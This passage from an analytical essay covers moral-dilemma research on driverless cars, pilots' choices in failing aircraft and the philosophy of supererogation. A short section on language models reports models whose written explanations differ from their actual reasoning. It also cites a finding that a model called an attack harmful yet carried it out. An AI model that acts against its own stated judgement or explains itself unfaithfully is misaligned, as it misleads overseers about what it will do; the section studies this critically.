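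People answered differently when asked about buying a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with somebody else, in some cases a family member, and still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a 100-point scale, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

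Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Participants seemed to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimized casualties, but each person has a reason to ride in one that protects him. Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring every car to minimize casualties. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing such sacrifices stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when a car would save ten people. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed a safer technology.

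The gap between approving of a car and wanting to own it is convincing because the same people gave both answers. The prediction about sales is much weaker, because nobody spent any money and the researchers had just asked participants to picture their own deaths. Real buyers would also think about price and comfort, and passengers in driverless taxis don't buy the car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their figures show public feeling at the beginning of a new issue and may not last.

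### When a survey forces a choice

*Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, 2023) reports that the Moral Machine survey had collected 39.61 million decisions by the time its results appeared in 2018. Each visitor saw 13 crashes and chose between two outcomes for each. The choices pitted humans against pets, passengers against pedestrians, larger groups against smaller ones, men against women, the young against the old, the fit against the less fit, high-status people against low-status people, and pedestrians crossing legally against jaywalkers. The survey also tested whether people preferred the car to stay on course or swerve. Worldwide, visitors tended to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

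Such a large sample makes random error very small, but it cannot correct for a leading question or for who chose to answer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* points out that people in countries with easy internet access are overrepresented in surveys of this kind.

The Moral Machine results seemed to show that people want cars to kill men rather than women, for example, and the poor rather than the rich. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the survey's trolley-style format produced this apparent preference for inequality. Participants could not answer that a car should ignore gender. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat people equally, participants overwhelmingly chose it.

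An invented example shows how a forced choice can mislead. Suppose 90 per cent of people want cars to ignore gender and pick at random when a survey makes them choose, while the other 10 per cent want cars to save women. The share of answers that save the woman is then

10% + ½ × 90% = 55%

With millions of answers, a lead of 55 to 45 percent is far too large to be chance. So a researcher could correctly report a preference for saving women even if nine people in ten had no such preference.

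In their reply, Awad and colleagues accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can affect the results, but still thought that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens prefer. Equal treatment does not determine where a car should go, since the car could choose at random or brake in its lane and hit whoever is there. Some people may also choose equality because it sounds respectable, even though they would save the child if forced to pick. Still, Bigman and Gray's question is the better one for a legislator deciding whether to ban the use of age or gender, as Germany did, because a forced choice only shows which way people lean when equal treatment is not an option.

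### Drivers in virtual reality

People answering a survey are onlookers with plenty of time to decide. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, used virtual-reality headsets to put people in the driver's seat. They recruited 216 unpaid volunteers, mostly through the University of Osnabrück in Germany, and analysed the choices of 189, whose average age was 24. The virtual car travelled through fog at a constant 36 km/h. Drivers had four seconds to pick one of two lanes with the arrow keys, and could no longer steer once the car was 15 metres from the people ahead.

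Nearly all the drivers saved the larger group. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, only 7, 12 and 7 of the 189 drivers hit the larger group. Most also saved children over adults, and adults over old people. Putting the single adult on a pavement made surprisingly little difference, since most drivers still mounted the pavement to save a larger group in the road. Germany's ethics commission, by contrast, would protect the person on the pavement.

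In six further trials, drivers could sacrifice themselves. Between two and seven adults stood in the left lane of a mountain road, and the right lane led over a cliff. Most drivers behaved as if they had a threshold, hitting groups below a certain size and driving over the cliff to spare larger ones. Across all drivers, the threshold that best fit their choices was between four and five people. Faulhaber and colleagues conclude that people are consistently willing to sacrifice themselves to save five or more.

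That conclusion is too strong. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) lists another analysis, apparently of the same 189 drivers, that puts willingness to self-sacrifice at 70 per cent for groups of five to seven. If the drivers are the same, nearly a third still chose to live. Faulhaber and colleagues also write that about half the drivers were willing to die to save one person, but no trial offered that choice, because the smallest group was two.

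Some drivers said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, and one had driven into the group for that reason, expecting injuries rather than deaths. The drivers had no brake, but a real car at that speed can stop in about 6 metres on a dry road, so it would not have hit anybody if it had begun braking 15 metres away. The experiment shows which lane people choose when the best option, braking, is unavailable. It is also weak evidence of heroism, because drivers who go over a virtual cliff are not risking their lives.

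Other simulations suggest that self-sacrifice depends a good deal on the set-up. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a study in which 40 people knew their own chance of surviving. Even when they had no chance, they refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios, and a better chance made them more willing to risk their lives. When children were in danger, only 18.8 per cent saved themselves. In a study of 60 people, participants sacrificed themselves more often when they had 5 seconds to decide than when they had 30. But in another study, with only 15 participants, nobody did.

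A choice made in very little time may not reflect the driver's values at all. In another experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 32 drivers had two seconds to react. Some had to hit either five pedestrians or one, and 43 per cent of them saved the five. The others could steer into an empty lane and hit nobody, but only 62.5 per cent did. Presumably nobody prefers hitting five people to hitting none, so the rest must have failed to notice the empty lane or reach it. Eye-tracking supports this, because the drivers looked to the sides less often in the critical moments. In an earlier trolley simulation that allowed four seconds, about 89 per cent of participants saved the five.

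### Whether people do what they say

The largest differences between judging and acting appear in the footbridge case. In one experiment, 20 people read about the heavy man on the bridge, and another 20 stood beside him in virtual reality with a joystick and ten seconds to decide. Twenty per cent of the readers thought it acceptable to push him and 10 per cent said they would do it, but 70 per cent of the people in virtual reality pushed him. A larger repeat of the experiment found 10 per cent among readers and 63 per cent in virtual reality, and a later version by other researchers found 18 and 53 per cent.

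The gap between written and simulated choices is smaller in other cases. When 40 people faced the ordinary trolley case in both forms, they chose to save the larger number 76 per cent of the time in writing and 95 per cent in virtual reality. In a pair of studies on car dilemmas, people made similar choices whether they read about the crash or faced it in a driving simulator. Written answers may therefore predict fairly well what people will do in a driving simulator, but poorly whether they will push a man off a simulated bridge.

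Nobody has fully explained the footbridge result. One theory is that people care more about the five workers when they can see them, but participants' choices did not change when researchers made the workers' deaths easier to see and hear. Pushing a virtual man is still hypothetical. Another team quoted by Pucci and Gagliardi says that acts in virtual reality are not identical to real ones, which have legal, physical and lasting emotional consequences.

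In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets of Ghent University describe giving people a choice that appeared to have real consequences. They showed participants two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. They told participants that in 20 seconds a machine would give the five mice a very painful but harmless shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine was fake and no mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know this.

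Of nearly 200 people who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button. Of about 80 others who only imagined the situation, 66 per cent said they would press it. People were therefore about twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone when the choice was imaginary (34 per cent against 16). The participants had also answered written trolley dilemmas. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the real button, but did predict some aspects of how they experienced the decision, such as how uncomfortable it made them.

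This is better evidence about conduct than headset experiments can provide, but it concerns brief pain to mice, and people may behave differently when a human life is at stake. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied in 2019 that Bostyn and his colleagues had misunderstood trolley dilemmas, which are best used to study how people think rather than to forecast what they will do. Their reply supports using dilemmas in psychology, but not using written answers to predict how drivers will behave.

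Car designers may not need such predictions. They have years to decide how a car should behave, so people's considered judgements seem a better guide than their reflexes. The psychologist Leon Sütfeld and his colleagues, who also studied drivers in virtual reality, think that a car's ethics should match the decisions people make in the same situation. But a driver with two seconds to react may hit five people when the lane beside them is empty, and nobody would want a car to copy him. Breaking a rule in a panic is no reason to reject it if the person approves of it on reflection. It is more worrying when his considered judgement changes with the format of the question.

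Training may change how a decision feels more than what a person decides. In a study of 60 people, paramedics and fire commanders made much the same choices in a virtual footbridge dilemma as the other participants, but their hearts raced less and they felt less regret after pushing the man.

### Everyday driving instead of disasters

In 2023, Cecchini and colleagues responded to these problems by proposing that researchers stop using trolley cases for this purpose. They think that the cases are so implausible that some people find them funny, and that they leave out the driver's character, which strongly affects how people judge an action. Serious crashes also usually follow smaller mistakes, so a car trained only on disasters might miss the warning signs. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, a 2019 study that used trolley-style crashes, similarly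 recommends that researchers turn to questions that are more likely to arise, such as how aggressively a car should overtake.

The team at North Carolina State University wrote six stories about ordinary driving, each in eight versions. The versions vary whether the driver is a good or a bad person, whether he keeps or breaks a traffic rule, and whether he arrives safely or has a collision. In two versions of one story, the driver stops correctly at a stop sign, then either reaches work on time or is hit by a truck that swerves into his lane. Participants watch a version and rate how acceptable it is. Shipman (2023), in *Ditching the trolley problem*, the university's announcement, describes testing algorithms as a later stage of the work.

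The first results came from written stories. *Morality on the road* (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, using one about a parent driving a child to school and another about a man taking a cat to the vet. The philosophers were more approving when the story had a good driver, when the driver obeyed the rules, and when the trip ended safely.

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) then gave the same two stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as computer-generated videos. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the average rating on a scale from 1 to 10.

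| Change in the story | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is good rather than bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| The driver keeps the rule rather than breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| The driver avoids a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

In the videos, the ethicists approved of drivers who obeyed the rules and gave little weight to whether there was a collision. In the written stories, collisions mattered most, and the ethicists preferred drivers who broke the rules. The researchers did not expect this reversal and say they have no compelling explanation. It also contradicts the 2025 result from almost identical stories. They suggest that readers may have regarded running a stop sign as a minor breach of convention.

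In a second experiment, 146 students watched videos of five stories on a 360-degree screen. All three factors affected their ratings in the expected direction, and the driver's character again had by far the largest effect. However, the bad drivers were extreme. One was an abusive parent and another was violent towards a stray dog, so viewers unsurprisingly remembered this behaviour and overlooked a minor bump.

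These stories are closer to everyday driving, and they don't require anyone to choose a victim. But the format still affects judgments, since even professional ethicists gave opposite verdicts on rule-breaking depending on whether they read the story or watched it. The researchers also acknowledge that participants judged human drivers and did no driving themselves. A study that varied only the style of driving would be more useful to designers, because a planner can be courteous or aggressive at a junction but cannot be an abusive parent.

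### Language models

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. For *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto gave four models Moral Machine scenarios. Like most people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences tended to be stronger. A model might nearly always choose an outcome that the public only mildly preferred.

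Rewording a dilemma can reverse a model's recommendation. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with human participants. The models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing, and most of them, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether to turn the trolley, and "no" again when asked whether to leave it on its course. Cheung and her colleagues traced these biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

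Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are more useful as a warning about method than as a description of current systems. A researcher who asks each question in only one form cannot tell whether the answers reflect a moral view or a tendency to say "no".

A model's explanations may not reveal how it reached an answer either. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway and colleagues gave models more than 600 trolley problems. The reasoning the models wrote before answering relied more on duties, while their explanations afterwards relied more on consequences.

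A model's actions can also differ from its judgement. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often called an attack harmful when asked separately, yet carried it out. Good answers to written dilemmas are therefore poor evidence that a system will behave well when it can act.

### Why a dilemma makes a poor benchmark

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that a moral dilemma cannot serve as a benchmark for machines, because it has no agreed right answer. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, works as a benchmark because a photograph labelled "cat" normally shows a cat. The percentage of photographs a program labels correctly therefore measures how well it recognizes what is in them.

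Nobody can label a dilemma in this way, because philosophers make dilemmas difficult on purpose. LaCroix says that philosophers learn only conditional claims from comparing cases, of the form "if your intuitions are such and such, then a certain principle explains why." Foot's cases of the tram and the judge can support a view about negative duties in this way, but they cannot show that a machine which turns the tram has acted rightly.

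Researchers who use the Moral Machine as a benchmark treat the public's answer as the right one. If 60 per cent of people would save the passengers in a crash and 40 per cent would save the pedestrians, a car that saves the passengers gets full marks and one that saves the pedestrians gets none. The score measures agreement with the majority, which may be worth knowing but is not the same as being ethical.

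Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, has said that its original purpose was only to describe people's preferences. But in a paper presented several months before the results appeared, he, two of his co-authors and other researchers proposed automating ethical decisions by combining people's votes. LaCroix objects that even if most people would do something, it does not follow that a machine ought to do it. He also worries that once such tests become standard, a company could call its car ethical for passing one.

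LaCroix considers the reply that, because there are no moral facts, public acceptance is the closest thing to a right answer. He accepts that a survey would then be the correct tool, but he objects that researchers often present their results as if they had measured ethics itself. Philosophers have not established which moral theory is correct. If they had, he would also accept dilemmas as a check on machines, since the theory would supply the answers.

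In the meantime, he accepts that researchers can use dilemmas as philosophers do, to draw out intuitions and find out what they depend on. They can also use people's answers as a stand-in for something else, provided that the answers represent it and the researchers remember what they are measuring. By this standard, the 2015 surveys are a reasonable measure of how Americans felt about cars that sacrifice their passengers, but it is misleading to treat them as proof that such cars are right.

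LaCroix is right that contested dilemmas have no right answer, but some dilemmas do have one. Foot could rely on her readers to be appalled by the judge who frames an innocent man, and almost all the drivers in Osnabrück saved six people rather than one. Engineers could reasonably test a planner on cases where nearly everyone agrees even after careful thought, such as whether to hit a person or a parked car. A planner that failed would need repair, but a pass would show only that it had avoided some obvious mistakes and would not help engineers decide how it should choose between a passenger and a pedestrian.

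## Pilots praised, excused and convicted

Pilots of failing aircraft have faced in real life the choice that volunteers faced on a cliff road in virtual reality. Some of these pilots have schools named after them, and one was convicted of a crime. But there is often little evidence about the last minutes of these flights, and people on the ground may be unable to tell whether a pilot chose to stay in the aircraft or ran out of time to leave.

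### Albert Hickman

Ensign Albert Hickman was a 21-year-old US Navy pilot in a training squadron at Miramar, an air station in San Diego. On 4 December 1959, he was returning from practice carrier landings in a McDonnell Demon, a single-seat jet fighter. At about 2,000 feet (610 metres), the airflow through the engine's compressor broke down and the engine failed. Part of the flight path to Miramar lay over Clairemont, a large suburb that had been grazing land until the 1950s.

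According to the usual account, Hickman chose not to eject. He opened his canopy, waved to warn the children at Hawthorne Elementary School, and steered the jet away, just missing the school's fence. It crashed in San Clemente Canyon, killing only Hickman and setting fire to 20 acres of brush.

News agencies described Hickman's actions as a rescue from the start. An Associated Press story printed the next day had the headline "Pilot Turns Disabled Jet From Schoolyard". The Navy awarded him the Navy and Marine Corps Medal, which recognizes heroism outside combat. A veterans' post, an elementary school and a sports complex in San Diego are named after him, and a veterans' memorial in the city added a plaque in 2019.

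The engine failure, the crash site and the single death are not in doubt, but Hickman's reasons are less certain because he left no account of them. People on the ground could see the jet turn and the canopy open, but not why he was still on board. Pilots also opened their canopies before a forced landing so that they could get out quickly, and he may have been looking for somewhere to land. The wave is the best evidence for the usual story. If the witnesses were right about it, he had seen the children and was thinking about them.

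The number of lives he saved is much less certain. In 2011, a history column in the San Diego Union-Tribune put it at "as many as 700". That looks like a count of everyone who might have been at the school, not an estimate of how many would have died. In Dhaka in 2025, a jet hit a school building with more than 100 pupils inside, killing 36 people on the ground. The Demon was roughly twice as heavy and might have killed more, but it would hardly have killed everyone at the school.

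The figure also assumes that the jet would certainly have hit the school if Hickman had ejected. A fairer estimate would be

expected lives saved = (chance of hitting the school if he ejects − chance if he stays) × deaths if it hits

Suppose, with invented figures, that an abandoned jet had a 20 per cent chance of hitting the school, that Hickman reduced this to 2 per cent by staying, and that a direct hit would have killed 40 people. He would then have saved about seven lives on average (0.18 × 40 = 7.2). That is about a hundredth of the figure usually given, but still a strong reason to stay.

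### The pilot who ejected

On 8 December 2008, another jet got into trouble on its way to Miramar. Lieutenant Dan Neubauer, a 28-year-old Marine, had taken off from an aircraft carrier in a twin-engine F/A-18 Hornet. A warning light indicated low oil pressure in the right engine, and he shut it down. Controllers directed him to North Island, a naval air station that is not surrounded by houses, but his squadron told him to fly on to Miramar, his home base.

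As he came out of the clouds at 2,500 feet, the left engine was losing power. He tried and failed to restart the right engine, and then the jet lost electrical power. He ejected at about 400 feet and came down in a tree in a canyon, with minor injuries. The Hornet crashed about two miles short of the runway and destroyed two houses. In one of them, it killed Youngmi Yoon, her mother, Suk Im Kim, and Yoon's daughters, 15-month-old Grace and two-month-old Rachel.

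People in San Diego soon compared Neubauer with Hickman. But Neubauer, too, had reportedly tried to steer away from homes and waited until the last possible moment to eject. Staying longer might not have helped anyone. A Hornet's engines drive the hydraulic pumps that move its control surfaces, so a pilot who loses both engines soon loses the ability to steer.

The Marine Corps investigators concluded in March 2009 that the crash was preventable. Mechanics had found a problem in the left engine's fuel system months before the crash, but the rules allowed them to postpone the repair, and the jet had flown 146 times since. The investigators blamed the squadron's leaders for "collectively bad decision-making" in sending Neubauer to Miramar. They also criticized his actions before he ejected, saying he should have consulted his emergency checklist, questioned the order more forcefully, and made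 a 90-degree right turn towards Miramar instead of a longer 270-degree left turn.

The Marine Corps removed four officers from their posts, including the squadron's commander, and disciplined nine other people. It grounded Neubauer but let him resume training on probation in late April 2009. Dong Yun Yoon, who had lost his wife, daughters and mother-in-law, publicly forgave him the day after the crash. In 2011, a federal judge ordered the government to pay Yoon and other relatives $17.8 million.

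The investigators held the pilot responsible for managing the emergency badly, but apparently not for saving himself at the end. They found more serious faults in the maintenance and in the decision to bring a damaged jet over a suburb.

### How long a pilot can wait

An ejection seat throws the pilot clear of the aircraft and then opens a parachute. The seats of the 1950s generally needed some height or forward speed to work. In 1961, a volunteer first tested a rocket-powered seat that could save a pilot from an aircraft standing still on the ground. Modern fighters have seats of this kind, but even these can fail to save a pilot who is close to the ground and descending fast, because the seat starts with the aircraft's downward speed. A rough rule is

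lowest safe height = sink rate × (reaction time + opening time) − height gained from the rocket

Suppose a pilot takes two seconds to react, the parachute takes three seconds to open, and the seat's rocket would lift the pilot 200 feet above a jet in level flight. If the jet is sinking at 100 feet per second, the pilot must decide to eject before it falls below 300 feet (100 × 5 − 200). At 200 feet per second, the limit is 800 feet. A pilot at 400 feet in the slower descent has one second left to decide.

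Banking makes this worse, because the rocket then pushes the pilot partly sideways. A pilot who turns sharply to avoid a building may therefore lose the chance to escape.

Crews learn to decide early whether to eject. American flight manuals commonly recommend ejecting at least 2,000 feet above the ground if the aircraft is under control, and at least 10,000 feet if it is not. If there is time, the crew should first point the aircraft towards an unpopulated area. Instructors stress that many pilots have died because they ejected too late, often while trying to save the aircraft.

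Turning the aircraft away early also protects people on the ground better than swerving at the last second. A jet flying at 100 metres per second in a 30-degree bank takes about five seconds to turn through 16 degrees. If it then flies another 2 kilometres before crashing, the turn moves the crash site about 570 metres to one side, compared with about 140 metres if it flies only another 500 metres. In many emergencies, a pilot who turns at 2,000 feet and then ejects can give people on the ground most of the protection that staying to the end would give them.

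The method fails if the aircraft is over a city with no open ground within reach, or if it cannot hold its course without a pilot. In July 1989, a Soviet pilot ejected from a MiG-23 over Poland because he believed the engine was failing. The engine recovered, and the empty jet flew about 900 kilometres to Belgium, where it hit a house and killed a young man.

A pilot's decision to stay in the aircraft is self-sacrifice only if he could probably still have ejected safely and he stayed, knowing the danger, to protect other people. A pilot who is trying to restart the engine may be hoping to save himself and the aircraft, and one who is already too low to eject safely no longer has a choice.

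Hickman's engine failed at 2,000 feet, where he could probably have ejected safely. By the time he passed the school fence, it was almost certainly too late to do so. If he gave up his life for the children, he probably made that decision some seconds earlier, when he may not yet have known which buildings he would pass.

### Herod and Li

The evidence is better when the pilot said something. On 15 March 1961, Captain Gary Herod of the Texas Air National Guard lost engine power shortly after taking off near Houston in a T-33 training jet. He turned back towards the airfield, then radioed that he was going to bail out. When the controllers asked him to confirm, he answered with his last words, "Not yet". The jet crashed in a vacant field surrounded by homes, and a nearby elementary school is named after him.

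Herod's exchange with the controllers shows that he was deliberately putting off leaving the aircraft, but not why. He may have been waiting until the houses were behind him, as the people who honour him believe. The crash site fits that explanation, and it is hard to think of another good reason to delay once he had given up on reaching an airfield. But he may also have expected to leave a few seconds later and misjudged how long he had. In that case he took a grave risk for other people but did not expect to die.

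Li Jianying, a colonel in the Chinese air force, had flown for 22 years when his fighter hit a flock of pigeons on 14 November 2006, according to Chinese reports. (Some English accounts say 4 November.) He was over an area with seven villages and 814 households, and the jet was carrying more than 800 litres of fuel and over 120 shells. Li radioed that he would attempt a forced landing and tried to set the jet down on a river bank, but it exploded on impact and killed him. In 2008, he shared first place in a Chinese state television award for the country's most moving people of the previous year.

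Officially, Li stayed with the jet because he knew it might kill villagers if he ejected. His radio message confirms that he chose to attempt a landing, but he could also have done so to survive and save an expensive aircraft. An experienced pilot would have known how dangerous a forced landing was in a loaded fighter, so he may well have been protecting the villages. But the claim about his motive comes from other people, and the air force and state media had an interest in presenting him as a hero.

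### Two explanations in Dhaka

On 21 July 2025, a Bangladesh Air Force training jet crashed into Milestone School in Dhaka about six minutes after take-off, while classes were in session. At least 37 people died, including 28 students and the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Towkir Islam Sagar. Another 173 people were injured.

The military's public relations office soon announced that the jet had suffered a mechanical fault and that Sagar had "made every effort to divert the aircraft away from densely populated areas". The head of the air force also blamed a technical failure the next day.

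An official committee reported in November 2025, after interviewing about 150 people and collecting 168 pieces of evidence. According to the government's press secretary, the committee found that Sagar had lost control of the jet because of his own operational error. It also found that the school building had only one staircase, though the building code required three, and that this had contributed to the number of deaths. It recommended moving initial air force training out of Dhaka.

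The committee's finding contradicts the military's explanation of the cause. It also makes the claim about steering harder to believe, because a pilot who has lost control of a jet has little power to direct it. The military made that claim long before anyone had finished investigating. Still, Sagar could have made a mistake and then done everything possible to keep the aircraft away from people.

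Reports of his last seconds conflict too. In some, the control tower told him to eject but he was too low to do so safely. In others, he ejected just before the crash, and rescuers found him alive and flew him to hospital, where he died. Either way, there is little evidence that he gave up a good chance of survival to protect the school.

A teacher at the school, Maherin Chowdhury, repeatedly went into a burning classroom and brought out more than 20 students before dying of her burns. Her motive is much easier to establish than any pilot's because she could have stayed outside and the people she rescued saw what she did.

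### The beach at Caparica

Light aircraft rarely have ejection seats, so their pilots come down with the aircraft. They can still choose where to land, and that choice can put either themselves or people on the ground in more danger. In Portugal, one such choice led to a criminal trial.

GPIAAF's *Paragem do motor em voo e subsequente perda do controlo em voo* (2018), the final report by Portugal's air and rail accident investigators, reconstructs the flight. On 2 August 2017, an instructor and his student were crossing the Tagus near Lisbon at about 1,200 feet in a two-seat Cessna 152. A violent updraught lifted the aircraft and the engine stopped, probably because a damaged valve in the carburettor had jammed. The instructor told the student to fly straight ahead while he tried to restart the engine. He made a distress call at 500 feet, 77 seconds after the failure, and only around then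 looked for a place to land. The investigators estimated that he had about 30 seconds left, although their own timings suggest nearly a minute.

He chose a beach at São João da Caparica and aimed for a part that seemed less crowded. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Cessna 152 CS-AVA, Wednesday 2 August 2017* describes the beach as full of bathers and the approach as silent. The student flashed the landing lights to warn people. The aircraft stalled, hit the sand hard and travelled 245 metres, killing a 56-year-old man and an eight-year-old girl. The instructor and the student were unhurt.

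Prosecutors charged the instructor, Carlos Conde de Almeida, with negligent homicide and dangerous operation of an aircraft. A court in Almada acquitted him on 14 May 2024, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *"Justice is done". Plane pilot that crashed in Caparica acquitted* (2024). Portugal Resident's *Court acquits pilot who killed two by landing on packed beach* gives the court's reasons. The judges were not satisfied that he had broken emergency procedures. They accepted that he could not have returned to Cascais, where he had taken off, or reached a quieter beach nearby. They also thought that ditching in the sea would almost certainly have killed him and his student. Prosecutors had argued that he had exchanged danger to himself and his student for the "safe death of others".

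Lisbon's Court of Appeal reversed the verdict. According to Portugal Resident's *Pilot was wrong to land on packed beach in August, killing beachgoers*, the judges found him seriously negligent because he had kept trying to restart the engine instead of immediately choosing a safe place to land. They gave him a prison sentence, suspended for four years on condition that he attend an aviation safety course.

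The delay reduced his choices a great deal. In still air, the distance an aircraft can glide is proportional to its height, so the area it can reach is proportional to the square of its height. At 400 feet, he could reach only about a ninth of the area he could have reached at 1,200 feet:

(400 ÷ 1,200)² = 1/9

Wind moves this area downwind but does not change its size much. The investigators also tested his options in a similar aircraft and weather. They could not glide back to Cascais, but they saw several possible landing sites near the point of failure and at least three more along the route he took. These flights are helpful but a little unfair to him, because the test pilots knew when the emergency would begin and did not have a dead engine to deal with.

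GPIAAF found that he had relied on a rule to land within 30 degrees of straight ahead, which applies only to engine failures just after take-off. He and the student also worked from memory instead of using the checklist. The investigators attributed the accident partly to air traffic rules, which had kept the aircraft at about 1,000 feet on that route, and to the flying school, which had not assessed the risks of crossing the water there. He was the only defendant, whereas in San Diego the Marine Corps punished 13 people besides the pilot.

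### Whether the conviction implies a duty to take the risk

The appeal judges' reported reasoning depends mainly on the pilot's failure to look for a landing place at once. If he had looked sooner, he might have found one that was safer for everybody, including himself. The duty the judges describe is to manage an emergency competently, which would usually improve the pilot's own chances as well. The prosecutors came close to saying something stronger, that a pilot must risk death rather than endanger strangers.

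The judgment, as reported, does not settle what he should have done at 400 feet, when he could only land on the beach or in the sea. A court could hold that he had a duty to ditch by then, because his own delay had created the dilemma. It could also hold that he was guilty because of the delay, even if nobody could reasonably expect him to ditch at that point. Portuguese criminal law can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a threat to his own life, if it would be unreasonable to expect him to act differently.

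The answer also depends on how dangerous ditching was. GPIAAF warns that a small aircraft may well overturn or sink quickly, even in a calm sea. The danger is serious, but the trial court exaggerated it by describing near-certain death. People often survive ditchings in light aircraft, and this one would have been close to a busy beach. However, the crew had no life jackets, although the school's rules required them, and the investigators found no evidence that the instructor had trained for ditching. They suggest that, for these reasons, he may not even have considered it. With better preparation, landing in the sea might have been a reasonable risk rather than a sacrifice.

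As pilot in command, he was also responsible for his student, who would have gone into the water with him. Hickman and Li were alone in their aircraft, so they could risk their own lives without endangering anyone else on board. The conviction therefore supports a role obligation to keep safer landing places within reach, and perhaps to accept some personal risk in doing so, but it only weakly supports a duty to die.

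### Which pilots people remember

Memorials give a misleading picture of how often pilots sacrifice themselves. A pilot who stays with a jet and crashes in an empty field may get a school named after him, but one who stays for the same reason and hits a house probably won't. If a pilot points the jet at a canyon, ejects and harms nobody, the local newspaper may report it for a day or two. Hickman's jet came down in a canyon. Neubauer landed in one, but his jet hit houses nearby.

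An invented example shows how this can affect which stories survive. Suppose 100 pilots die in failing jets over towns. Twenty stayed to protect people on the ground, and the other 80 were trying to restart the engine or had no time to leave. Sixteen of the 20 miss every building, and so do 40 of the 80, by luck or because they were aiming for open ground to save themselves. Local people see 56 jets miss their homes and may call all 56 pilots heroes, although only 16 of them, fewer than three in ten, stayed to protect people on the ground.

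Witnesses can also be wrong about what an aircraft did. After an airliner crashed in Queens, New York, in November 2001, the NTSB collected accounts from 349 people. About a fifth remembered it turning right, and about a fifth remembered it turning left. A witness who says that a jet "turned away from the school" may have the direction wrong, and is also attributing an intention to the pilot that nobody on the ground can see. Witnesses interviewed later may also have already heard the heroic version.

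Bereaved families, air forces and journalists all have reasons to prefer the heroic version, and the dead pilot cannot correct it. A particular pilot may still have been a hero, but a radio recording or a flight recorder is much better evidence than a headline. A recorder can show whether the pilot was turning towards open ground, trying to restart the engine, or no longer in control. So Herod's two words are better evidence that he made a deliberate choice than the estimate of 700 lives is that Hickman did.

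## Why self-sacrifice is praised

If Hickman or Herod stayed with his jet to protect the people below, most people would call him a hero and add that nobody could have demanded it of him. Philosophers have found it hard to explain why he was free to eject if staying was the best thing he could do. It is also unclear whether people who name a school after such a pilot are honouring the lives he saved, the life he gave up, his reasons for giving it up, or the kind of man he was.

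### Urmson's soldier

The British philosopher J. O. Urmson began the modern discussion in 1958 with his essay *Saints and Heroes*. According to Archer, in *Heroic Supererogation*, Urmson thought that moral theories had traditionally recognized only three kinds of action: duties, such as keeping a promise; wrongs, such as murder; and acts that do not matter morally, such as choosing mint ice cream over vanilla.

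Urmson imagined a squad of soldiers practising with live hand grenades. A grenade slips from one man's hand and rolls near the squad. One soldier throws himself on it and dies, saving his comrades. Urmson denied that this was the soldier's duty, because nobody could reasonably have demanded it or blamed him for holding back. But the act plainly isn't wrong, and it would be absurd to call it morally neutral.

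The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes the gap more formally. A duty is good to do and bad to omit, a wrong is bad to do and good to omit, and an indifferent act is neither good to do nor bad to omit. The soldier's act is good to do but not bad to omit, so it needs a fourth category, the supererogatory. The word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due. Medieval Catholics believed that the saints had done more than they needed for their own salvation, and that the Church could use the surplus merit to help sinners. Luther and Calvin replied that nobody does even all that God requires.

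Urmson also had a practical reason for limiting what duty demands. He thought that if the basic moral code asked too much of ordinary people, they would come to see duty as unattainable and stop following the code as a whole. This is a good reason not to demand heroism, but it does not show that a soldier who holds back has done nothing wrong. A society might have to tolerate some wrongs because condemning them would do more harm than good.

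### Why the best act is not a duty

Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, traces the puzzle to the seemingly compelling principle that an act is obligatory if there is more reason to choose it than to choose any alternative. If this is true, anything short of the best act is wrong, and nobody can go beyond duty.

One response is that people only have to do well enough. Muñoz rejects this using a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which a building is collapsing with two people inside. A passer-by can walk away, hold open a small gap to save one of them, or hold open a larger gap to save both. Either rescue will crush both his arms. Most people think he may walk away, but that it would be wrong to sacrifice his arms and save only one person. Saving one is better than saving nobody, so if saving nobody is good enough, saving one must be too. A minimum standard therefore cannot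 explain why saving only one is wrong.

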